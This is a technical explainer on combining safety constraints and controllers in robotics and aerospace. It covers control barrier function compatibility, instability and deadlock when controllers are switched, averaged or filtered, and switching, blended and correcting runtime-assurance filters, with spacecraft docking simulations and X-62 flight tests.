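Safety-critical systems usually have several constraints, each with its own barrier condition. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines these conditions as compatible at a state if a single command satisfies all of them.

Suppose a pusher at position z follows the cart along the track at a speed of 0.5, and the cart has to stay ahead of it as well as keep x at or below 1. With the same factor of 2 in both barrier conditions, the command must satisfy

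0.5 − 2(x − z) ≤ u ≤ 2(1 − x).

The cart can always satisfy either condition alone, by moving fast enough or by stopping. It can satisfy both only if 0.5 ≤ 2(1 − z), so the pusher must be at least 0.25 from the limit. Once the pusher is closer, no command satisfies both conditions, wherever the cart is. Raising the factor from 2 to 5 delays the conflict until the gap is 0.1, but no factor can prevent it.

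When the command is a single number, the conditions are compatible if the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound. Cohen and colleagues describe a more general test for commands with several components. The test multiplies each condition by a non-negative number and adds the results. Whenever the command cancels out of the sum, the remainder must be non-negative. For the cart, adding the two conditions cancels u and leaves 2(1 − z) − 0.5, which is negative when the gap is less than 0.25, so the conditions are incompatible there.

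Some combinations of constraints are always compatible. If the cart only has to stay between 0 and 1, the conditions are −2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − 2x, and this range is never empty. Cohen and colleagues prove this more generally for systems with upper and lower limits on several outputs, provided there are as many command components as outputs and the commands can steer each output independently. Their proof assumes that the commands have no limits.

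Limits on the command can create a conflict even with a single constraint. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration between −2 and 2. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the system satisfies all its constraints, but the barrier condition for one of them, x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which is above the limit of 2. The paper resolves the conflict by making the rules for approaching two position limits stricter, which excludes such states from the set that the filter protects. All the conditions are then compatible throughout the smaller set if the factor in α is at least 7/19 (about 0.37).

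They also give a test for conflicts that no choice of this factor can remove. These occur where the barrier terms the factor multiplies are zero, so increasing it has no effect. The designer then has to change the constraints, the actuators or the protected set.

Enforcing only some constraints does not protect the others. In a simulated flight, a filter that limited roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load on the aircraft reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. When the filter enforced all three limits, the load peaked at 0.00771 g.

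### Minimum and maximum

A designer can also combine several barrier functions into one. The minimum of h₁ and h₂ is non-negative only where both are, so it describes the intersection of their sets, while the maximum describes the union. As Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeSpace*, if a system can stay in each of several sets, it can also stay in their union, because it can keep using the controller for the set it is in. But it may be unable to stay in their intersection. The cart can stay ahead of the pusher forever or stay below 1 forever, but it cannot do both. Taking the minimum combines the two requirements into one function but does not make them compatible.

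Where two barrier functions are equal, their minimum has a kink, and the command generally has to satisfy the conditions for both. Ong and colleagues define a property called conjunctive compatibility, which covers minimums, maximums and other combinations. It requires that at every state in the combined set, one admissible command strictly satisfies the conditions for all the barrier functions that are non-negative there. The researchers prove that if this property holds, a single filter can keep the system in the combined set, with commands that change continuously and no switching between controllers. The filter relaxes the conditions for any sets the system is outside.

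In one simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Joining five small safe sets let the satellite follow a path along the edge of the permitted region, which it could not do with one set.

The barrier functions of controllers A and B are conjunctively compatible, even though averaging the two controllers is unsafe. The command (−x, −y), which sends the robot straight towards the origin, raises both h_A and h_B everywhere except at the origin. A filter that imposed both conditions on the averaged command would therefore keep the robot safe, though a robot starting from (1, 1) would stop near (1.1, 1.1).

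### Checking a whole region

Compatibility at the current state does not guarantee compatibility at the next one. Checking every state is impossible, so engineers would like to check a few and draw conclusions about the states in between. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2025), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example in which this fails. The command must lie between 0 and 10 and satisfy

x ≤ u ≤ (10 − x)/(4 − x)².

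At x = 0, any command from 0 to 0.625 works, and at x = 3, any command from 3 to 7 works. At x = 1.5, no command works, because it would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.36.

The paper provides three certificates that extend compatibility from a set of corner states to every state between them. All three assume that the part of each condition that doesn't involve the command is concave, so its value between corners is at least the corresponding weighted average of its corner values. They also restrict how the command's coefficients may curve as the state changes.

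The interval certificate applies when, at each corner, each command component affects all the conditions in the same direction. It gives a range for each component that satisfies the conditions at every corner, and any command within those ranges then satisfies them throughout the region. The common-command certificate uses a single command that satisfies every condition at every corner. For a model of three heated rooms that must stay between 25 and 30 degrees, setting each heater valve to 0.78 satisfies all six conditions throughout the region. In simulations from ten random starting points, the temperatures always stayed in range with this setting and always left it with the original controller.

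Sometimes no common command exists. In another of the paper's examples, the command must lie between −1 and 1, but the state (0, 1) requires a command of −0.9 or lower and (0, −1) requires 0.9 or higher. The blend certificate allows each corner its own command and interpolates between them, so a state halfway between two corners receives the average of their commands. This differs from averaging two controllers at one state, because a command may have a different effect at each corner.

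Let b₁ and b₂ be the coefficients of the command in one condition at two corners, and let u₁ and u₂ be the commands there. Multiplying the average coefficient by the average command gives a result that differs from the average of b₁·u₁ and b₂·u₂ by

−¼(b₁ − b₂)·(u₁ − u₂).

If this is negative, interpolation can use up the safety margin that existed at the corners. The certificate therefore requires (b₁ − b₂)·(u₁ − u₂) ≤ 0 for every condition and every pair of corners. In the example that failed at x = 1.5, the coefficient for the upper limit is −16 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 3. With commands of 0.5 and 3 at those corners, the product is 37.5, which violates this requirement.

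If the coefficients are the same everywhere, the product is zero, and a designer can blend any commands that work at the corners. Linear systems with linear barrier functions have constant coefficients, and the paper gives adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as examples. The coefficients are also constant in the system that needs opposite commands at (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the origin, halfway between those points, the commands −0.9 and 0.9 average to 0, which satisfies both conditions. The certificates are sufficient but not necessary, so the constraints may still be compatible if all three fail.

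## Why can sound controllers oscillate or stall once combined?

A barrier proof shows that a system stays in its safe set, but not that it settles down or gets anywhere.

### Safety, stability and progress

A controller is stable about a goal state if small deviations from the goal stay small and eventually die out. Safety and stability are independent. A robot that circles forever inside a fence is safe but never settles, and a stable controller can break a constraint on its way to the goal. Progress is a third property, because a robot can also be stable about a state other than the goal, as happens in many deadlocks.

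Suppose a robot moves in a plane at whatever velocity it is commanded, and its goal is the origin. It has two controllers, which are stronger versions of the pair that left the safe square when averaged:

Controller 1: u = (10y − x, −y)

Controller 2: u = (−x, 10x − y)

Each controller multiplies the robot's position (x, y) by a matrix to get its command. The matrices, written row by row, are A₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]. A controller is stable if the eigenvalues of its matrix, which determine how fast deviations grow or shrink, all have negative real parts. Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so both controllers are stable.

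But the deviations can grow before they shrink. From (0, 1), controller 1 moves the robot to x = 10te⁻ᵗ at time t, which peaks at about 3.7 before it decays. If x had to stay below 2.5, controller 1 would break the constraint by itself, even though it is stable.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable combination

The equal-weight average of the two matrices is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], with eigenvalues 4 and −6. Along the diagonal, the robot's distance from the goal grows 55-fold per unit of time. If controller 2 has weight w, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 10√(w(1 − w)), so the blend is unstable for any w between about 0.01 and 0.99.

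Now suppose an arbiter alternates between the controllers and leaves each one active for a time t. One full cycle multiplies the robot's position by

e⁻²ᵗ [[1, 10t], [10t, 1 + 100t²]].

Without the factor e⁻²ᵗ, this matrix has determinant 1 and trace 2 + 100t², so its eigenvalues are eˢ and e⁻ˢ, where sinh(s/2) = 5t. The deviation shrinks from cycle to cycle only if s is less than 2t, which means

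sinh t > 5t.

This holds when t is longer than about 3.58.

| Time each controller stays active | Change in the deviation per unit of time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 45 |
| 0.5 | × 9.9 |
| 1 | × 3.7 |
| 2 | × 1.6 |
| 3 | × 1.1 |
| 3.58 | × 1.0 |
| 5 | × 0.8 |

Controller 1 turns a deviation in y into a larger one in x. If controller 2 takes over before the deviation in x has decayed, it produces a still larger one in y. Each controller has time to shrink the deviation it enlarged if switching is slow enough. As switching gets faster, the growth approaches the 55-fold rate of the average, so arbitration that switches infinitely fast has the same effect as fusion.

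Switching can also destabilise a system that stays stable under averaging. Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine give an example in *A separation principle for linear switching systems* that amounts to a weight on a lightly damped spring whose stiffness is either 1 or 3. The weight comes to rest if the stiffness is fixed at either value or anywhere in between. But if the spring is soft whenever the weight moves away from the centre and stiff whenever it moves back, the oscillation keeps growing. The soft spring lets the weight swing further out and the stiff one returns it faster, so each swing out and back multiplies its speed at the centre by about 1.7.

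### A function that every controller lowers

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum. A controller that steadily lowers V brings the system to the goal. If every controller lowers the same V, then V keeps falling however the arbiter switches between them. V also falls under any weighted average of their commands, for the same reason that a blend of commands satisfies a barrier condition that each command satisfies.

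Controllers 1 and 2 have no common Lyapunov function because their average is unstable. The two springs also have no common Lyapunov function, even though their averages are all stable.

*Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives a condition under which stable linear systems share a quadratic Lyapunov function, so any switching between them is stable. The condition uses the differences AB − BA, which measure how much the order in which two matrices are multiplied matters, and further differences built from those. It holds if the resulting family has a property called solvability. Stable controllers meet the condition if they all pass deviations in the same direction, for example from y to x but never back. Controllers 1 and 2 fail it because they pass deviations in opposite directions.

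The requirement excludes many usable combinations, such as controllers 1 and 2, which work well together if the arbiter switches every five units of time. Blanchini and colleagues add that some systems are stable under any switching but have no common quadratic function, so an engineer who searches only for quadratic ones may reject a sound design.

### Waiting before the next switch

A dwell time lets each controller have its own Lyapunov function. Suppose each function falls at a relative rate of at least r while its controller is active. At a switch, the value of the incoming controller's function may be up to μ times that of the outgoing one. If each controller stays active for at least τ, the value changes by a factor of at most μe⁻ʳᵗ from one switch to the next, with t = τ. The system is stable if

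τ > ln μ / r.

For controller 1 we can use V₁ = 0.0025x² + y², and for controller 2 the same function with x and y swapped. Then r is 1.5 and μ is 400, so a dwell time of 4 is enough. The exact threshold for equal intervals is 3.58, but a dwell time of 4 also covers irregular switching. For the spring, a similar calculation gives a dwell time of about 55, or nearly nine full swings at the lower stiffness.

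Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed this rule. They proved that the controllers need to stay active long enough only on average. The number of switches in any period of length T must satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is now the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. If τ is long enough, the system is stable for any N₀. The deviations still die out in the end, but each extra switch in a burst can raise V by a further factor of μ, so a large N₀ permits a large excursion first. For a system with a constraint to keep, that excursion may matter more than the eventual stability.

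Waiting out a dwell time before switching controllers can also be dangerous. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003) point out in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* that the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the dwell time ends. In a nonlinear system, the state may even escape to infinity in that time.

A short delay is enough to make the robot hit the wall. Suppose the arbiter gives control to seek-goal when the robot is four units from the wall and travelling towards it at speed 2. Avoid-wall has to take over within 0.45 units of time to prevent a collision, but the dwell time keeps seek-goal in control for 0.5. By then the robot is 2.875 units from the wall at speed 2.5 and needs 3.125 units to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.7.

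An arbiter can avoid this by letting the safe controller take over at any moment and requiring the dwell time only before switching back. Hespanha and Morse's theorem covers such a rule. If the safe controller always stays active for at least τ′, at most 2 + 2T/τ′ switches occur in a period T, which corresponds to an average dwell time of τ′/2. To get the same average dwell time as a symmetric rule, the safe controller's minimum active time must therefore be twice as long.

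An arbiter can also choose controllers by state instead of by time. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design several backup controllers that must return the system to its normal operating region by a deadline. Each backup has a Lyapunov function and a region that the system never leaves under that backup's control. Among the backups whose region contains the current state, the arbiter picks the one with the largest guaranteed decrease in its Lyapunov function.

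They convert the deadline into a minimum rate of decrease. If the safe region extends up to 4 units from the goal, the edge of the normal region comes as close as 1 unit, and the deadline is ten control steps, V must fall by at least

1 − (1/4)^(2/10) ≈ 0.24,

or 24 per cent, at each step. But the formula leaves out the temporary growth that their own definition of stability allows. A controller like controller 1, which can enlarge a deviation almost fourfold before reducing it, would need a faster rate.

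### Chattering and hysteresis

The cart that must stay below x = 1 chatters if an arbiter switches between its primary command of 3 and its backup command of −1 at a single threshold. Suppose the arbiter selects the backup when x is at least 0.9 and the primary otherwise. In the ideal model, the arbiter switches infinitely fast and the cart stays at 0.9. The backup is active three quarters of the time, so the cart stands still, as it did in the blend that gave the backup a weight of 0.75.

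A real computer cannot switch infinitely fast. If it updates the command every 0.05 units of time, a cart just short of 0.9 can travel another 0.15 and pass the limit before the backup takes over. Proofs also have to exclude infinitely fast switching, because they usually follow the system from one switch to the next.

Hysteresis uses separate thresholds for switching over and switching back. If the backup takes over at 0.9 and returns control at 0.7, the cart needs 0.2 units of time to move back and 0.067 to move forward again, so the arbiter switches 7.5 times per unit of time. This removes the chattering, but the cart still oscillates between 0.7 and 0.9 without getting further. Returning control later only takes more time, whereas taking over later, at 1.1 for example, breaks the constraint.

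An arbiter can also apply hysteresis to evidence about which controller suits the system. Hespanha and colleagues consider a system with unknown properties and a set of controllers, each designed for a different possibility. For each possibility, a monitoring signal measures how far the predictions have been from the measurements. The arbiter keeps the active controller until its signal is at least 1 + h times the smallest one. As long as the signals stay above some positive minimum, the arbiter cannot switch infinitely fast.

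They also derive a limit on the number of switches. With m controllers, and signals scaled so that they never decrease, it is

N ≤ 1 + m + m ln R / ln(1 + h),

where R compares any one signal at the end of the period with the smallest signal at the start. For three controllers and R = 10, a hysteresis constant h of 0.1 allows up to 76 switches, while h = 1 allows only 13. The price is that with h = 1 the arbiter keeps a controller until its signal is twice as large as the best one.

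Earlier proofs for this kind of arbiter relied on the switching eventually stopping. Hespanha and Morse note that it rarely does when there is noise. They showed instead that hysteresis keeps the average dwell time long enough if h is large enough and the monitoring signals discount old errors slowly enough. The system then stays within bounds even if the switching never stops.

### Making any switching harmless

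For a single linear system, an engineer can remove the need to wait between switches. *Switching between stabilizing controllers* (Morse and Hespanha, 2002) considers controllers that each stabilise the system when used alone. According to Blanchini and colleagues' summary of the result, such controllers can always be implemented so that the system remains stable under any switching.

The same controller can have many implementations. They respond identically to measurements while the controller stays active, but keep different internal variables, and these determine what happens at a switch. The construction that Blanchini and colleagues describe has four steps:

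1. Build one stable controller that always runs, together with a model that estimates the system's state.
2. Reproduce each original controller by adding a stable filter, which receives the difference between the predicted and actual measurements.
3. Rescale the internal variables of the filters so that the sum of their squares is a common Lyapunov function.
4. Switch only between the filters.

The prediction error does not depend on which filter is active, so switching cannot feed a growing deviation back into the filters. The result applies even to controllers 1 and 2, but it requires giving them internal variables they did not have before.

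The engineer needs an accurate linear model and must be able to rebuild every controller, which rules out any component whose internal workings are unknown. The theorem also guarantees only stability and not constraint satisfaction, so the robot may still make a large excursion after a switch.

Blanchini and colleagues extend the result to systems that themselves switch between configurations, provided the controller knows the current configuration without delay. A suitable combination does not always exist for these systems, but they give a necessary and sufficient test for whether one does. This leads to what they call a switching manager, which acts only after the configuration changes. They illustrate it with the spring.

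### Controllers with different targets

These stability results assume that all the controllers aim for the same state. Mizzoni, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)*, study a robot with more quantities to control than motors. Their example, a simulated arm with three joints and two grippers, can track only three of seven quantities at a time, such as the two coordinates of one gripper and one joint angle.

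Each set of quantities has a stable controller, but the errors in the others can build up while the robot ignores them. The required dwell time after the first switch is

τ = (1/r) ln(Kn(ε + N)/ε).

Here r is the rate at which errors decay, n is the number of quantities tracked at once, and K measures how much an error can grow when the controller changes. N is the largest mismatch between the targets of different sets, and ε is the tolerance added to N. With r = 1, K = 2, n = 3 and no mismatch, the dwell time is 1.8. With N = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it rises to 4.2, and the guarantee still covers only errors above 0.11, a threshold that no dwell time can bring below N.

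In the simulation, the arm moved to items that appeared at different times and used five sets of quantities in turn. A quantity that belonged to two consecutive sets kept converging through the switch. Mizzoni and colleagues recommend choosing targets for the inactive quantities that agree with what the active ones imply. A designer can do that for two grippers on one arm, but not for avoid-wall and seek-goal, whose purposes conflict.

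### How a safety filter can trap a robot

A safety filter can stall a robot without any switching. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) analyses a controller that combines a Lyapunov function for reaching the goal with a barrier function for avoiding obstacles. At each moment, the controller computes the smallest command that satisfies the conditions set by both functions. The barrier condition is strict, so when the two conflict, the controller gives up progress by relaxing the goal condition at a penalty. This ensures that a solution always exists.

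In their example, a robot can move in any direction in a plane. Its goal is the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V = 3x² + ½y², so the command (−6x, −y) lowers it fastest. This command corrects horizontal deviations six times as strongly as vertical ones.

Suppose a filter makes the smallest possible correction to that command. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the command is to move straight down at a speed of 4.5. The filter cancels the whole command, and the robot stops.

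After a small nudge, the robot returns to the top of the obstacle. If it moves 0.1 to the right along the edge, the goal command pulls it back at 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The edge slopes slightly there, so part of the downward command pushes the robot further right, but only at 4.5 × 0.1/1.5 = 0.3. Any robot on the edge within about 66 degrees of the top, on either side, gets stuck in the same way. Reis and colleagues report that even a robot starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the goal.

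With equal weights, the pull back would be only 0.1 and the push outwards still 0.3, so the robot would slide round the obstacle. The top would then be a saddle point like those of a navigation function. For this obstacle, the trap is stable when the sideways weight is more than three times the vertical one, where three is the resting point's distance from the goal divided by the obstacle's radius. A larger obstacle at the same resting distance has a flatter edge, so it traps the robot with a smaller difference in weights.

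Relaxing the goal condition can also make a system stop short of its goal, even far from any obstacle. Suppose x drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to half its distance from it, and the controller requires V = ½x² to fall at a relative rate of at least 1. If p is the penalty for relaxing that requirement, the system settles where x² = 1/p, which is one unit from the goal when p = 1 and 0.1 units away when p = 100. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points for a general class of systems and shows how to choose p so that unwanted ones disappear or stay close to the goal. It also proposes a modified controller.

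Raising the penalty does not free a robot stuck above the obstacle, because its resting point depends only on the directions of the two gradients. Reis and colleagues instead rotate the Lyapunov function as the robot approaches the obstacle. After a quarter turn, the strong pull is vertical and the weak one is sideways, so a robot near the top slides off. An additional barrier condition keeps the pull towards the goal from lining up with the direction away from the obstacle. They prove that if the barrier function is convex and the commands can affect every part of the system's motion, no resting points remain on the edge of the safe set. In their simulations of this method, every robot reached the goal, including in two systems with nonlinear drift.

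Even with the resting points removed, a robot could circle endlessly and never reach its goal. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) cites work that describes both such cycles and paths that run off to infinity under safety filters.

Switching between constraints can also prevent stalling. Jiang and Clark compared three filters on their square-obstacle example. The first merged the four linear barrier functions into one, and the robot stopped at an unintended resting point. The second enforced several conditions at once where their regions met, and the robot also got stuck. Changing how strictly either filter limited the robot's approach only moved the sticking point closer to or farther from the obstacle. The third enforced one barrier function at a time, and the robot reached its goal from the same starting position.

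Their two-threshold rule has a second version, in which the filter switches to another barrier function when the current one leaves too little room for any command, but only if the new one leaves clearly more. This version can certify some combinations that the original rule cannot, but verifying it for the same obstacle took 49 seconds, about 300 times as long. In the simulation, arbitration between constraints freed a robot that fusing them had trapped, though only one layout was tested and the guarantee covers only safety.

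### Two robots in each other's way

Robots with safety filters can also block each other. Suppose two robots travel towards each other along a line and must keep their centres at least three units apart. Each robot's goal is three units beyond the point where they meet, and a shared filter makes the smallest total change to their commands. When the robots are three units apart, the filter cancels both forward commands if they are equally strong. If one robot is further from its goal, its command is stronger, and the filter makes the other robot back up until the commands are equal and both robots stop.

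Each robot is now 4.5 units from its goal and 1.5 from the meeting point, like the robot above the round obstacle, so the same calculation applies. With equal weights, the slightest sideways nudge makes the robots rotate around each other and pass. If each corrects sideways deviations more than three times as strongly as forward ones, they return to the line and stay stuck. Precise lane keeping is usually desirable, but here it makes the deadlock stable. In a corridor too narrow for passing, the robots stay stuck whatever the weights.

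The filter treats the robots symmetrically, so it favours neither. A right-of-way rule can resolve the stall by making one robot move aside or reverse until the other has passed. This adds arbitration above the filter, which continues to prevent collisions.

### Mechanisms, symptoms and remedies

| Method | Mechanism | Symptom | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | each controller enlarges a deviation left by the last | growing oscillation | common Lyapunov function | may not exist |
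| Switching | the same | the same | dwell time | can delay a necessary takeover |
| Switching | the same | the same | compatible implementations | needs a linear model and access to every controller |
| Switching | opposite commands on either side of a threshold | chattering | hysteresis | slower oscillation may remain |
| Switching | controllers have different targets | new errors at every switch | compatible targets | impossible if the purposes conflict |
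| Averaging | the blend passes deviations back and forth | steady growth | common Lyapunov function, or one controller at a time | arbitration needs slow enough switching |
| Averaging | commands cancel | standstill | select one command | may cause chattering |
| Filtering | the correction cancels the goal command | stable resting point at an obstacle | rotate the Lyapunov function or switch constraints | arrival is not guaranteed |
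| Filtering | the goal condition gives way to drift | resting point away from obstacles | higher penalty for relaxing it | may only move the point closer to the goal |
| Filtering | two robots' commands cancel | both robots stop | right-of-way rule | one robot has to give way |

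## Should a safety backup switch in, blend in or correct?

A safety filter can respond to an unsafe command by handing control to a backup controller, blending the backup's command with the primary's, or changing the primary's command just enough to make it safe. Each method can guarantee that the agent meets a safety constraint, but they differ in how abruptly they act, how much computation they need and what engineers have to verify.

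### Three rules and what they require

The Simplex architecture, which dates from work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, switches between a primary controller and a backup. A monitor lets the primary's command through only if the backup could still keep the system safe after that command is carried out.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two forms of this test. In the explicit form, engineers compute the safe set in advance, and the monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in it. In the implicit form, the monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state. The manoeuvre must respect the constraints throughout and end in a small set of states known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft.

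The primary can never take the system into a state the backup cannot handle, so engineers can replace the primary without repeating the safety proof. They have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic rather than the primary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a version that needs no assumptions about the backup. The monitor checks each manoeuvre the backup proposes and stores the latest one that passed. If the backup later fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the system follows the stored one to its end. The safety proof then depends entirely on the monitor's predictions. ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft used the Simplex architecture, and a later version allowed other filters.

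A blended filter sends the motors

(1 − λ) × the primary's command + λ × the backup's command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h)).

Here h is the smallest safety margin the system would have if the backup took over now. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the weight at a margin of 3 and 90 per cent at a margin of 0.1. A larger β delays the backup's influence until the margin is smaller. Engineers must verify that the backup, acting alone, keeps h from becoming negative.

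The correcting filter relies on optimisation, so engineers must show that the barrier conditions keep the system in the safe set and that some available command always satisfies those conditions. If they can write down the safe set explicitly, the filter needs no backup. Otherwise, the filter can simulate a backup manoeuvre, but it needs extra computation to work out how a small change in the current state would alter that manoeuvre.

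### Four filters for one docking

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* tested both switching and correction, each with an explicit and an implicit safe set. In the simulation, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another that is in a circular orbit around the Earth. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at docking and rises by about 0.0041 metres per second for every metre of distance, reaching 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre. Its speed along each axis is also limited to 10 metres per second. The primary controller is aggressive and ignores both limits. Every run starts with the two spacecraft 9.85 kilometres apart and advances in one-second steps.

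All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. The computing times in the table are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

| Filter | Behaviour near the limits | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | travels along the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit correction | slows down early and never touches the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | chatters between primary and backup | 11.31 |
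| Implicit correction | looks the same as explicit correction | 13.33 |

Most of the computing time goes to simulating the backup rather than to the optimisation. Correction takes more than three times as long as switching when the safe set is explicit, but only 18 per cent longer when it is implicit.

The chattering may come more from the choice of backup than from the implicit test. The explicit switch made a small change to an unsafe command, replacing it with the one that put the spacecraft exactly on the limit. The implicit switch used a backup controller that steers towards a parking orbit. This backup could pull the spacecraft away from the limit, and the primary would then push it back. The experiment changed the test and the backup together, so it cannot separate their effects.

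The researchers recommend an explicit safe set wherever engineers can define one. They recommend switching when processing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. For physical tests and operational use, they prefer correction because it interferes less with the primary controller and handles multiple constraints better. This advice is based on a single task that suited explicit filters unusually well. The researchers calculated that the thrusters could keep the spacecraft within its limits from any permitted state, so the safe set was the same as the limits, which is rare.

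### Giving control back

A switching filter also needs a rule for ending a takeover. An unlatched takeover ends as soon as the primary's command passes the test again. This keeps the interruption short, but the filter can chatter, switching rapidly between the primary and the backup. A latched takeover continues until a separate release condition holds, such as the backup completing its manoeuvre or a person checking the system. The release condition prevents rapid switching much as a dwell time does, but it makes the interruption longer.

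The docking study combines both kinds in a series of plans, each of which sacrifices more of the mission than the one before. Plan A is the primary controller, and Plan B is a filter that intervenes temporarily. If Plan B is not enough, or an operator wants time to investigate odd behaviour, Plan C latches and steers the spacecraft into an elliptical path around its target that it can follow without using fuel. Plan D is meant only to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for instance by turning its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to the Earth.

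### A blend that bounces off the wall

Van Wijk and colleagues test the exponential blend on the same system as the robot that must stop at a wall. The wall is at position zero, the primary controller always accelerates towards it at +1, and the backup always accelerates away from it at −1.

The blend is safe because, at the edge of the safe set, h is 0, so λ is 1 and the command comes entirely from the backup. The backup never takes the system out of the safe set, so the blend cannot either. The proof holds for any primary controller, because the primary has no influence at the edge, where the system would have to cross to leave the set.

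Yet in the simulation the robot oscillates near the wall. A calculation for the ideal case shows why. Let h be the distance from the wall at which the robot would stop under full braking, which is d − v²/2 while it is approaching, and let β be 1. From a standstill four units away, the robot speeds up, brakes and stops 0.02 units from the wall. It could safely stay there, but with h at 0.02 the backup has 98 per cent of the weight and drives it back to 1.56 units. The robot next reverses direction at 0.24, 1.23, 0.34 and 1.09 units. The swings shrink slowly around 0.69, where the weight is one half and the two commands cancel.

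The exponential weight depends on how much margin is left, but not on whether the margin is shrinking. Van Wijk and colleagues instead choose the smallest weight that satisfies the barrier condition. If h may fall no faster than its own value per unit of time, the weight for the approaching robot is

1 − h/(2v), or 0 if this is negative.

At speed 2, the backup has no weight six units from the wall, half the weight at four units and all of it at two. When the robot is at rest, the margin is not shrinking and the backup has no weight, so it does not push the robot away. The robot keeps creeping closer to the wall without turning back. The oscillation also disappeared in van Wijk and colleagues' simulation.

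For this robot, the smallest weight gives the same result as the correcting filter, because mixtures of +1 and −1 cover every acceleration the robot can produce. With several actuators the two filters differ. In an aircraft, a single weight shifts both the roll and pitch commands towards the backup's, even if only the roll command is unsafe. But the single-weight filter needs less computation. For an aircraft model with eight state variables, it integrates 24 equations along the backup's path, compared with 72 for the correcting filter. In a simulated flight along a boundary, the exponential blend never let the aircraft cross but made it roll back and forth, while the smallest weight kept it steady.

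### A pilot tries to break the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes flight tests of the exponential blend on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to try out new control software. The filter completed all 14 test points during five flights in September 2024. An AI can fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees.

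In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup's weight never reached 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the weight soon fell and the aircraft responded normally.

Another test used a geofence, a vertical boundary around restricted airspace. The filter turned the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the weight stayed close to 1 and the aircraft held its course. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach a geofence, an altitude floor and an acceleration limit over ten minutes.

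The aircraft exceeded only its acceleration limit. This limit applied to the load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and its pilot in multiples of normal gravity, or g. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the measured load overshot it by fractions of a g. The software enforced this limit by capping the commanded load, so the blend was not at fault. The designers had assumed that the actual load would follow the command without overshooting, but the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way. The researchers suggest a more cautious cap or a better model of the actuators.

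The oscillation from the simulations also appeared in flight, where the aircraft moved gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. The designers could have reduced this by giving the backup more weight near the limit, but they thought it more important for the pilot to keep some authority there. The filter also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

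These flights are good evidence that the filter can withstand a determined pilot on a real aircraft, even though its model ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a point. But fourteen test points are too few to reveal rare failures, and the flights did not include a switching or correcting filter for comparison.

### The case for switching

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, argue for Simplex on computers with little processing power and strict deadlines. They say that a correcting filter can chatter when constraints switch on and off near the edge of the safe set, and that its optimisation may take too long or have no solution. In a blend, conflicting commands can cancel each other or create unintended resting points, and a cautious weight may bring in the backup too early.

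In the docking simulations, by contrast, a switching filter chattered and the correcting filters were smooth, so the details of a filter seem to matter more than its type. The objection to blends is stronger. Their safety proof is short, but it does not establish whether the system settles down, and the robot bouncing off the wall shows that it may not do so for a long time. Jäger and colleagues built only a Simplex system, so their experiments do not compare the three methods.

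One design addresses the usual weakness of Simplex, a safe set so cautious that the backup takes over too soon. A wheeled robot has to stay within one metre of a path. For each range of path curvature, engineers calculate in advance the states from which a backup can bring the robot back. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the states calculated for that range. The robot has two backups, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually returns to the path sooner. The primary regains control only after the robot enters a smaller region around the path in which the backup is provably stable.

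The researchers tested the system by reversing the primary's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same model used for the calculations, the monitor needed to look only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. They then repeated the test with a real robot on circular paths of three curvatures.

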